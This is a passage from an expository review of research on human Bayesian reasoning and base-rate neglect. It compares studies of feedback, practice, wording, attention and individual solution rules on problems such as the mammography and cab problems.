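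Before the main experiment, Schulze and Hertwig tried out the same two problems on 10 children and 10 adults, who received counts and a picture of all the cases but did not watch anyone draw cards.

| Correct answers | Percentages | Cards and counts | Picture and counts (pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3% | 53% | 50% |
| Adults | 18% | 79% | 75% |

Participants did far better with the cards than with percentages, and children who saw the cards did far better than adults who did not. But people in the pilot did almost as well without the cards. With only ten people in each pilot group, the true difference could be large in either direction, but there is little sign that drawing cards one at a time helped much beyond the counts. Schulze and Hertwig call for a study that directly compares cards with pictures and counts.

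The adults' results have another weakness. Adults who read percentages worked alone, while those given cards sat with an experimenter who read the problem aloud. Which adults received cards depended partly on whether an experimenter was available. All the children had an experimenter with them, so this difference cannot explain their improvement.

Even the children's 3% may be too high. Three children solved the glove problem in percentages, but two of them had apparently subtracted the false-alarm rate of 40% from 100%, which happens to give the right answer. They made the same subtraction in the other problem and got it wrong.

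People with statistical training also seem to benefit from seeing cases. In 2011, Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer let people run simulations of several probability problems, including Bayesian ones, and see the outcomes. Schulze and Hertwig report that this improved the answers of both people who knew statistics and people who did not.

### The change of method after 1967

Psychologists judged human reasoning favourably in 1967, when Peterson and Beach wrote their review, but unfavourably by 1974. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that this view changed partly because experimenters stopped giving people a chance to learn. They classified the methods of 604 experiments, including those that Peterson and Beach reviewed, those in the four early articles by Kahneman and Tversky, and many later ones.

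| | Reviewed by Peterson and Beach | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | 163 | 30 |
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people instead of objects | 3% | 78% |
| Typical (median) number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |
| Offered payment or another incentive | 37% | 33% |

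Later researchers mostly kept to the new method. In experiments on Bayesian reasoning published after 1974, practice and feedback were rare and the median number of answers was 7. Lejarraga and Hertwig found the same pattern in research on three other well-known errors of judgment.

The analysis shows that the two verdicts were about different situations. Someone who answers one written question has no chance to notice and correct a mistake, so the answer is weak evidence of how that person would do after a month of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky even converted the bag task into this form by having participants read about a finished sample and give a single estimate, instead of revising it after each chip. The analysis also makes some rival explanations less likely, because the two sets of experiments used incentives about equally often and did not clearly differ in the kinds of people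 who took part.

But the table can't show that the loss of learning caused the more negative verdict, because other things changed at the same time. Experimenters switched from chips to people, and a sketch of a man like Jack can bring a stereotype to mind, unlike a red chip. Many of the earlier bag experiments made the two kinds of bag equally common, so ignoring the base rate wouldn't have caused an error. Peterson and Beach were also surveying a whole field, while Kahneman and Tversky wrote their problems to find out which mental shortcuts people use. Such problems work best when the shortcut gives a wrong answer.

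Lejarraga and Hertwig explain that the published results do not allow a direct comparison of accuracy. Edwards and his colleagues plotted hundreds of estimates from each of a few people against Bayes' rule, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one typical answer from a large group. The researchers also judged performance by different standards, with Edwards giving people credit for revising in the right direction even when they revised far too little.

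The older method did not make people accurate either. Edwards's five undergraduates stayed too cautious over hundreds of estimates without feedback, and some of the newspaper editors still made large errors using the method. To show that learning matters, researchers have to vary the opportunity to learn while keeping the problem the same.

### When feedback helps and when it doesn't

Koehler's 1996 review, on which Lejarraga and Hertwig draw, describes several experiments with feedback. In one, which Melvin Manis and colleagues published in 1980, people looked at photographs and guessed whether each person pictured was for or against using seat belts. About the people pictured, the correct answer was "for" 80% of the time. People who found out after each guess whether they were right soon guessed "for" about 80% of the time, while those without feedback did so about half the time.

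Feedback clearly taught these people the base rate, but they may not have made the best use of it. If the photographs gave no useful clues, someone who always guessed "for" would be right 80% of the time, while someone who guessed "for" for a random 80% of them would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Koehler also cites the 1981 study of doctors seeing patients with a cough as evidence that experience teaches base rates, because the doctors relied heavily on pneumonia being uncommon. But they greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia in the patients they thought most likely to have it. Doctors can apparently learn from experience that a disease is rare and still misjudge how much a patient's symptoms change the probability of having it.

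Feedback may also do little for people who think they already know the answer. The economists Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel tested this in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), using the numbers from the cab problem. A project succeeds 15% of the time, and a test of its prospects is right 80% of the time. The chance of success is therefore 41% after a positive test and 4% after a negative one. Participants estimated these chances over 200 rounds and saw how the projects turned out. One group knew the 15% and the 80% from the start, while another had to learn everything from the outcomes.

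Participants could have learned a lot from the outcomes. In 200 rounds, about 58 tests will be positive, and about 24 of those projects will succeed. A person who believes a positive test means an 80% chance of success should expect about 46 successes, nearly twice as many. Yet the people who knew the rates at the start learned less from the outcomes than the people who had to discover the rates.

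Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel argue that people who were given the rates formed a wrong but convincing picture of the problem. Someone who reads that the test is right 80% of the time may conclude that the answer is 80%, feel sure of it and stop paying attention to the results. Without the rates, people have no ready answer, so they have a reason to keep track of the results.

This limits what can be inferred from the analysis of 604 experiments. Restoring feedback to the usual word problems might not help much if people read the percentages first and settle on an answer. The participants in Berlin also received both a description and cases, but the description came after the cards and used counts, which are less likely to suggest a wrong answer.

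### Practice without a lesson

Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (August 2026) reported what happens when people simply solve more problems in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*. The 256 participants, aged 19 to 77, lived in the United Kingdom and took part online. About two thirds had a university degree.

Every problem was about a test for "Disease X" and gave counts for 100 people. One had the same numbers as the red-nose problem in Beijing, so the answer was again 8 out of 17. Some participants always had to work out how many of the people who tested positive were ill. The rest had to work out how many of those who tested negative were healthy, in problems with equally difficult arithmetic.

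On the first day, everyone solved four problems. The next day they practised on six new ones, in one of three ways:

- One group read plain text and received no feedback.
- Another read text with the important words and numbers highlighted, and learned after each answer whether it was right or wrong.
- The last group received the same feedback and watched a 32-second animation in which 100 figures were sorted by disease and test result.

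Nobody explained how to solve the problems. Participants solved the original four problems again right after the practice and once more 8 to 10 days later. They then solved four problems that asked about the opposite test result.

| Question and type of practice | First test | After practice | 8–10 days later | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result, plain text | 35% | 60% | 59% | 59% |
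| Positive result, highlighting | 39% | 66% | 64% | 54% |
| Positive result, animation | 49% | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| Negative result, plain text | 43% | 74% | 67% | 65% |
| Negative result, highlighting | 32% | 64% | 54% | 59% |
| Negative result, animation | 40% | 54% | 54% | 62% |

Averaged across the six groups, the success rate rose from 39% to 65% after practice and, more than a week later, was still 61%. Between the first test and the delayed one, the groups with plain text improved by about 24 percentage points, the groups with highlighting by about the same amount, and the groups with the animation by only about 15. Some differences between groups were statistically significant, but they did not consistently favour either kind of help. The result was similar among people who had solved none of the first four problems and therefore had the most room to improve.

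What people had learned is less clear. The four test problems were identical each time, so participants may have become familiar with those particular problems. Pighin and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone remembered the numbers for more than a week. That is reasonable, but it does not apply to the questions about the opposite result, which had the same correct answers, such as "8 out of 17", as the problems participants had just solved in the same session. The answers matched because the researchers had swapped the numbers of sick and healthy people to keep the arithmetic equal. The results therefore give only limited evidence that people could apply what they had learned to new problems.

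The experiment also had no group that took the tests without the practice, so the effect of the six practice problems cannot be separated from the effect of seeing the test problems again. It did not test feedback alone either, since everyone who received feedback also had highlighting or an animation. Every problem used counts, so the text had already made the groups shown in the animation fairly clear. Pighin and colleagues suggest that the animation might help more with problems that use percentages.

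Despite these limits, the size of the improvement matters for judging short courses. The German medical students who took a one-hour class gained 21 percentage points on a question stated in counts, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with. People in Pighin and colleagues' experiment improved by at least as many points with no instruction. Repetition seems to help less when questions use percentages, since the German students who took three tests without a course improved by only about 10 points.

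The improvement also suggests that some people who fail at first do not need to be taught how to solve the problem. Those who practised on plain text were given no method and did not find out which answers were right. They may just have needed several attempts to work out which groups to compare.

### Starting from one's own knowledge

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the base rate or the cases that revealed it, but people usually have to rely on what they already know. In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how well people do this when predicting everyday things, such as how long a person will live or how much money a film will make.

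In one question, a friend quotes line 5 of a poem, and participants guess how many lines the poem has. Suppose that half of all poems have 10 lines and half have 40. If the friend chose a line at random, line 5 had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up in a short poem and a 1 in 40 chance in a long one. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the poem is short. Real poems vary much more in length, but a good guess still combines the evidence with knowledge of how common each length is.

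The best way to guess a total from the amount so far depends on the subject. Most lifespans are fairly close to the average, so a good guess for a young man is roughly the average lifespan, while a good guess for a man of 95 is only a few years more. A few films earn vastly more than the rest, so a good guess for a film's total earnings is some multiple of what it has earned so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that people's median guesses followed these patterns and were often close to the answers Bayes' rule gives with real data. When people knew little about a subject, such as the reigns of the pharaohs, their guesses had roughly the right pattern but were too high.

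A group's median answer can be close to the Bayesian one even if not every member is a good Bayesian. In 2008, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that similar medians could arise if each person remembered only a few examples, because different people's errors would largely cancel out. In a stricter test, researchers ask each person to estimate every quantity that Bayes' rule requires, then compare the answer calculated from those estimates with the person's own answer.

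*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) reports an online experiment. Participants imagined a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated how likely each was to be the doctor. They then read that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again for that person. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers used these figures to calculate what each participant's second estimate should have been.

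In a second experiment, participants considered a man or a woman who had communicated with air traffic control during a flight and estimated how likely that person was to be the pilot. The table gives the average estimates.

| Person described | Estimate by Bayes' rule | Estimate people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Man who performed surgery | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Woman who performed surgery | 72.2% | 78.0% |
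| Man who spoke to air traffic control | 94.0% | 89.7% |
| Woman who spoke to air traffic control | 63.1% | 67.8% |

All four averages are within 6 points of the correct figure, far closer than people usually get on the mammography problem. Cao and colleagues conclude that people combined their starting beliefs with the evidence much as a statistician would.

People look less accurate when their answers for the man and the woman are compared. By Bayes' rule, their own beliefs implied a difference of 15.5 points in the surgery problem, but their answers differed by only 8.4. In the pilot problem, the implied difference was 30.9 points and the actual difference was 21.9. As in the problem about engineers and lawyers, people used the base rate but gave it too little weight.

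The surgery problem was also easy for some participants, because as many as four in ten thought that no nurse ever performs surgery. For them, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, so the correct answer is 100% whatever the base rate. Their answers can't show whether they would have used the base rate if it had affected the answer.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reanalysed the answers of the 294 people who had read about surgery. Their estimates also differed depending on whether they judged the man or woman before or after considering how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so at least some participants were probably working out their beliefs as they went along.

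Cao and colleagues found that people may also reject a base rate on moral grounds. After the pilot problem, the same participants read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 79% chose the statement that the two were equally likely to be doctors. On average, participants rated a stranger who said the man was more likely to be a doctor as somewhat unfair and unintelligent, although their own estimates about the pilots had followed the same reasoning. Some people who leave a base rate out of an answer may therefore understand its relevance but think it wrong to judge a person by it.

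People who update well from their own beliefs can also get the wrong answer if those beliefs are wrong. The American practitioners, for example, misjudged what the positive mammogram meant mainly because their starting estimate was far too high.

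## From 2022: which rule each person uses

The average estimates about doctors and pilots came close to Bayes' rule, but a group's average can be close even when few of its members reason well. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) asked people online about two urns. Urn A holds 80% green balls and 20% blue ones, and urn B holds the reverse. A computer picks A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, then draws a green ball. The chance that the ball came from A is 57%, and the average answer was 52%, which makes people look nearly right and slightly too cautious. But hardly anyone answered 52%. Many people said 25%, the base rate, or 80%, the hit rate, and others said 50%.

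Exact answers are more informative than averages, because different mistakes often lead to different numbers.

### The answer each rule gives

In *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023) tried to explain people's answers with Bayes' rule and five incorrect rules. The table shows the answer each rule gives to the mammography problem, the cab problem and the Harvard problem (which has a base rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a hit rate that readers have to assume is 100%). For comparison, it also shows the answer people would get if they ignored only the base rate.

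| Rule | Mammography | Cab | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the hit rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Repeat the base rate | 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Joint occurrence (base rate × hit rate) | 0.8% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 70.4% | 60% | 95% |
| 100% minus false-alarm rate | 90.4% | 80% | 95% |
| Bayes' rule | 7.8% | 41% | 2.0% |
| For comparison: ignore only the base rate | 89% | 80% | 95% |

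In the mammography problem, each row gives a different answer, so an answer of 80% points to the inverse fallacy. In the cab problem, three rows give 80%, so that answer doesn't show which rule a person used. In the Harvard problem, the inverse fallacy would give 100%, but the most common answer was 95%. The doctors who gave that answer may have subtracted the 5% false-positive rate from 100% or ignored the base rate, but they did not just repeat the hit rate.

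Some wrong rules come closer to a solution than others. Joint occurrence is the numerator of Bayes' rule, and Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, describe it as a partial step towards the Bayesian answer. A person who answers 0.8% only has to divide by the share of all women who test positive, while a person who answers 80% has not yet used the base rate, so a teacher would need to tell them different things.

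A wrong rule can also give a right answer. Two of the Berlin children, for example, solved the glove problem correctly by subtracting the false-alarm rate from 100%.

Even when someone's answer exactly matches a rule, the match does not show why they gave it. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage note that psychologists have called repeating the hit rate the inverse fallacy, the conversion error and the "Fisherian algorithm". They also note that psychologists have explained it both by representativeness and by confusion between a conditional probability and its inverse. A person who copies the most prominent number in the text would give the same answer.

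### Ten thousand answers

Woike and colleagues gathered more than 10,000 answers from 4,188 people to 106 problems from earlier research. The six rules accounted for 64% of the answers. According to Fenwick and colleagues, an answer counted as a match only if it was within 0.1% of a rule's figure. Together, the six matching ranges cover little more than 1% of the scale from 0% to 100%, so answers spread evenly over the scale would rarely match by chance. However, people who guess tend to choose round numbers, and base rates and hit rates are often round numbers too, so guesses could match more often than this suggests. The narrow margin could also miss some good reasoners because, taken literally, it excludes anyone who rounds 7.8% to 8%.

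Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage allowed a margin of 1 percentage point for rules that require a calculation. This allows for rounding, but an answer of 1% to the mammography problem then fits both the base-rate and joint-occurrence rules.

Some of the remaining 36% of answers may follow no rule. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage mention that many of the Salzburg students said they had guessed. A guess can be any number, so researchers cannot test for guessing the way they test for a rule.

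Woike and colleagues also ran three experiments to check whether people had used the rules their answers matched. Those whose answers matched Bayes' rule overwhelmingly reported using the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while those whose answers matched a simpler rule reported using fewer figures. Answers that matched Bayes' rule also took longer on average. Fenwick and colleagues object that these results show which figures people used but not how they combined them. For example, someone might have pictured 1,000 women and counted, without thinking of the formula.

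The story in a problem may affect which rule people choose. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage analysed 1,773 answers from 500 people to 19 problems. They classified each problem by whether it was about something abnormal (such as a disease), whether much was at stake, and whether it focused on one individual or on the numbers. Most of the characteristics they examined were related to people's answers, and the relationship was stronger when the problem used percentages than when it used counts. The size of the correct answer did not seem to affect which rule people used. The analysis was exploratory, and 19 problems are too few to separate the effects of several characteristics reliably.

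### Separate rules or a weighted sum

A rival theory is that people weight the figures and add them, for example 40% of the base rate plus 60% of the hit rate. Woike and colleagues showed with simulations that this theory can fit a group's answers best even when it predicts no individual's answer.

Suppose half of a group always answers with the base rate and the other half always answers with the hit rate. In the cab problem, half would say 15% and half would say 80%, so the average would be 47.5%. The formula "half the base rate plus half the hit rate" gives the group's average on this and every other problem, even though nobody in the group combines the two rates.

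The formula can even seem better at predicting new answers. If a researcher predicts 47.5% for everyone in the cab problem, each prediction is wrong by 32.5 points. If the researcher instead picks one of the two rules at random for each person, half the predictions are exactly right and half are wrong by 65 points. The average error is the same, but a common scoring method squares each error before averaging, which penalises large errors more. The formula's score is then 1,056, compared with 2,113 for picking rules at random, where lower is better.

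*On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by studying people one at a time. It also tests whether base-rate neglect occurs outside the usual kind of problem, in which the base rate is very low, the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. (The base rate was 5% or less in 11 of Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage's 19 problems.) Neglect occurred in a much wider range of problems, but people fell into two groups, one that almost entirely ignored base rates and one that almost entirely took them into account.

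A weighted sum best described the people who ignored base rates, and a Bayesian model best described the others. Stengard and colleagues found little evidence for models based on simple rules. The leading models performed similarly, however. In an earlier draft of *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, a Bayesian model with overly cautious priors did best overall, with the weighted sum just behind.

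Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) argue that people might add because the multiplication Bayes' rule requires is much harder for the mind than addition. If so, people should do well when a problem is restated so that adding gives the right answer.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they appear, because four of the five wrong rules are themselves weighted sums. In general, a weighted sum has the form

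answer = constant + a × base rate + b × hit rate + c × false-alarm rate

and the rules correspond to particular weights.

| Rule | Constant | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the hit rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat the base rate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 100% minus false-alarm rate | 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Joint occurrence is the only rule that does not fit this form, because it multiplies two of the figures. A person who always repeated the hit rate would fit both accounts, but researchers would normally prefer the simple rule because it has no adjustable weights. The lack of support for such rules suggests that few of Stengard and colleagues' participants used the same one every time. The others may have actually weighed and added the figures, or they may have switched between rules.

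Averages cannot distinguish these possibilities even within one person. Suppose a problem has a base rate of 30% and a hit rate of 60%. Someone who adds 40% of the base rate to 60% of the hit rate will answer 48%. Someone who gives the base rate as the answer two times in five and the hit rate three times in five will also average 48%, but will never answer 48%. If the base rate rises to 50%, both averages rise to 56%. To tell these people apart, researchers would have to give each person many problems, choose numbers that keep the rules' answers far apart, and check whether the person's answers fall on those figures or between them. The data from Woike and colleagues are poorly suited to this because they include only two or three answers per person on average.

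### Attention and wording

Bordalo and colleagues have direct evidence that people switch rules. They also reworded the urn problem as a cab problem with the same numbers, in which 25% of the cabs are Green and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was Green. Far more people answered 80%, and the cluster of answers at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people solved both versions, much of the difference came from those who answered with the base rate for the urns and the hit rate for the cabs. Yet people who relied on one figure tended to rely on it again in a similar problem. The choice of rule therefore seems to depend on both the person and the wording.

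They explain this by saying that people notice one feature of a problem and neglect the rest, much as a viewer of the duck-rabbit drawing sees either a duck or a rabbit but not both. Someone who thinks only about which urn the computer picked will answer 25%, someone who thinks only about the colour of the ball will answer 80%, and someone who notices neither will answer 50%. Only someone who attends to both will reach 57%.

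In this theory, a feature attracts attention when the wording makes it prominent or when it clearly favours one possibility. Bordalo and colleagues measure how clearly it does so by dividing the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. This gives 0.5 for the choice of urn (25% and 75%) and 0.6 for the colour of the ball (80% and 20%). A person who correctly considers both features compares a 20% chance of urn A and a green ball with a 15% chance of urn B and a green ball, which gives only 0.14. This correct approach attracts the least attention because the two features favour different urns.

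Bordalo and colleagues tested the theory by changing the problems and asking people how they had reached their answers. A higher hit rate drew more attention to the evidence and led more people to give the hit rate as their answer. Wording that emphasised whether the evidence matched one of the possibilities had the same effect, and it accounted for nearly all of the difference between the urn and cab problems. Presenting the figures as counts made people less likely to neglect either the base rate or the hit rate. But when the question left out the alternative possibility, many people given counts answered with the joint occurrence.

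The theory also applies to coin tosses. When people were asked whether six heads or five heads followed by a tail was more likely, 54% correctly said that the two were equally likely. This rose to 68% when the question stated that the first five tosses were heads and asked about the last. The new wording made it easier to see that only one toss mattered. These effects of wording are stronger evidence than people's reports about their own thinking, because people didn't choose which wording they received, while their reports could partly be explanations they made up afterwards.

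Eye tracking measures attention without relying on what people say. Yin, Shi and Liu (2025), in *Effect of hit rate and cognitive style on Bayesian reasoning*, tracked the eye movements of 52 Chinese students who didn't know Bayes' theorem as they solved the mammography problem. The students paid most attention to the hit rate, less to the false-alarm rate and least to the base rate. This fits how often people answer 80%, the hit rate, although people can look at a number without using it. The sentence about false alarms also took up about 10% more of the screen than the others, which may have increased the time students spent on it.

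Yin and colleagues also compared students who were good at finding simple shapes hidden in complicated pictures with students who were less good at it. They report that the less skilled group's attention varied more with the hit rate, but their table shows the opposite. The skilled students' gaze settled on something an average of 328 times when the hit rate was 80%, 157 times when it was 50% and 177 times when it was 10%. The less skilled students' averages hardly changed (191, 171 and 191). The published averages also imply that one of the six groups had only six people, so the comparison doesn't reliably support either conclusion.

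*Effect of Probability Information on Bayesian Reasoning*, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, raises the possibility that people start from the hit rate and then adjust for the base rate. Differences in the hit rate affected the recordings earlier than differences in the base rate did. People who adjust this way should give answers between the two figures, as with a weighted sum, and not exactly at one of them. But an early response to a number does not prove that people use it as a starting point.

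### Two hundred and forty quick choices

Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, collected enough answers from each person to compare individuals. Their 151 participants each made 240 quick choices similar to those in the engineer-lawyer problem. For example, a group has 50 bodybuilders and 950 accountants, and a randomly chosen member is described as "muscular". Participants chose the more likely profession and rated their confidence. The researchers varied the base rates and used language models to measure how strongly each adjective suggested one profession over the other.

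About 54% of participants relied mainly on the stereotype, 17% mainly on the base rate, and 28% used both more evenly. Beucler and colleagues explain all three groups with a single process in which people build up evidence until they have enough to choose. The evidence is a weighted sum of the stereotype and the base rate, and only the weights differ between people.

This model predicts that extra thinking will not help people who rely heavily on stereotypes. Suppose there are 19 accountants for every bodybuilder, and "muscular" fits bodybuilders ten times as often as accountants. The correct odds of bodybuilder to accountant are 10 to 19, so an accountant is more likely. A person who ignores the base rate sees odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a bodybuilder, and waiting for more evidence of the same kind only makes the wrong choice more certain. The modelling results are preliminary. A choice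 between two professions also cannot show whether someone used a simple rule or very uneven weights, because both lead to the same choice.

### A second base rate

The positive result in the mammography problem has a base rate of its own, since 10.3% of all women test positive. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can neglect this figure as well as the base rate of the disease. The argument treats a judgment as

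P(D|H) × P(H)ᵃ / P(D)ᵇ

where a weight of 1 means that a person takes the base rate in question fully into account and a weight of 0 means that they ignore it.

| Weight on how common cancer is (a) | Weight on how common positive results are (b) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| ½ | ½ | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.8% |

People who commit the inverse fallacy ignore both base rates, while those who use joint occurrence ignore only how common positive results are. Giving both base rates half weight matches the formula that did best in an earlier comparison of 41 models of how people judge whether two things go together.

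Shavit draws on experiments in which people learn whether one event predicts another. Suppose one warning sign appears 24 times and is followed by illness 18 times, while another appears 8 times and is followed by illness 6 times. Illness follows each sign 75% of the time, but people tend to judge the more common sign to be the stronger predictor. They seem to respond to the 18 cases of illness without allowing for how often the sign appears. Other explanations are possible, such as people giving too much weight to cases where the sign and the illness occur together.

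Shavit's argument is mathematical, and nobody has yet tested its central prediction, that the two weights can change independently. But the argument does show that some experiments cannot detect neglect of the second base rate. For example, participants in Beucler and colleagues' task compared two professions given the same adjective. How common the adjective is affects both possibilities equally, so it cancels out.

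### Success as a learned skill

Most of this research classifies errors. Fenwick and colleagues argue that psychologists should also study people who reliably succeed, and treat their success as a skill. They build on Gigerenzer's idea that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of simple methods that suit different situations. For example, fielders catch a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating where it will land. Researchers found this method by watching people who were good at catching.

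The wrong rules for Bayesian problems are less useful, since they usually give wrong answers. For problems in percentages, Bayes' rule is the only rule in Woike and colleagues' set that works in general, but Fenwick and colleagues suspect that successful people have other such rules. Just as a child who cannot yet multiply 3 by 5 can add 5 three times, an expert might solve the mammography problem by multiplying odds, picturing a tree or recognising that the question is about everyone who tests positive.

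Fenwick and colleagues base their model of how people acquire such tools on research on chess and memory. Chess masters learn through practice to recognise patterns of pieces. A student who could at first repeat about 7 digits learned to repeat more than 80, partly by treating them as running times. The researchers suggest that experts in probability likewise learn to recognise the structure of a problem and choose a suitable method. They distinguish this skill from medical expertise, since a doctor may know which symptoms matter without knowing how to combine probabilities.

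Part of this account has good evidence. Different people's answers match different rules, and randomised trials show that short courses can teach methods that work. The claims about how experts solve these problems are a proposal based on other skills, which Fenwick and colleagues themselves call "programmatic". Nobody has yet specified or tested how a person chooses one method over another. Fenwick and colleagues propose comparing experts with novices by recording their eye movements and asking them to think aloud as they work.
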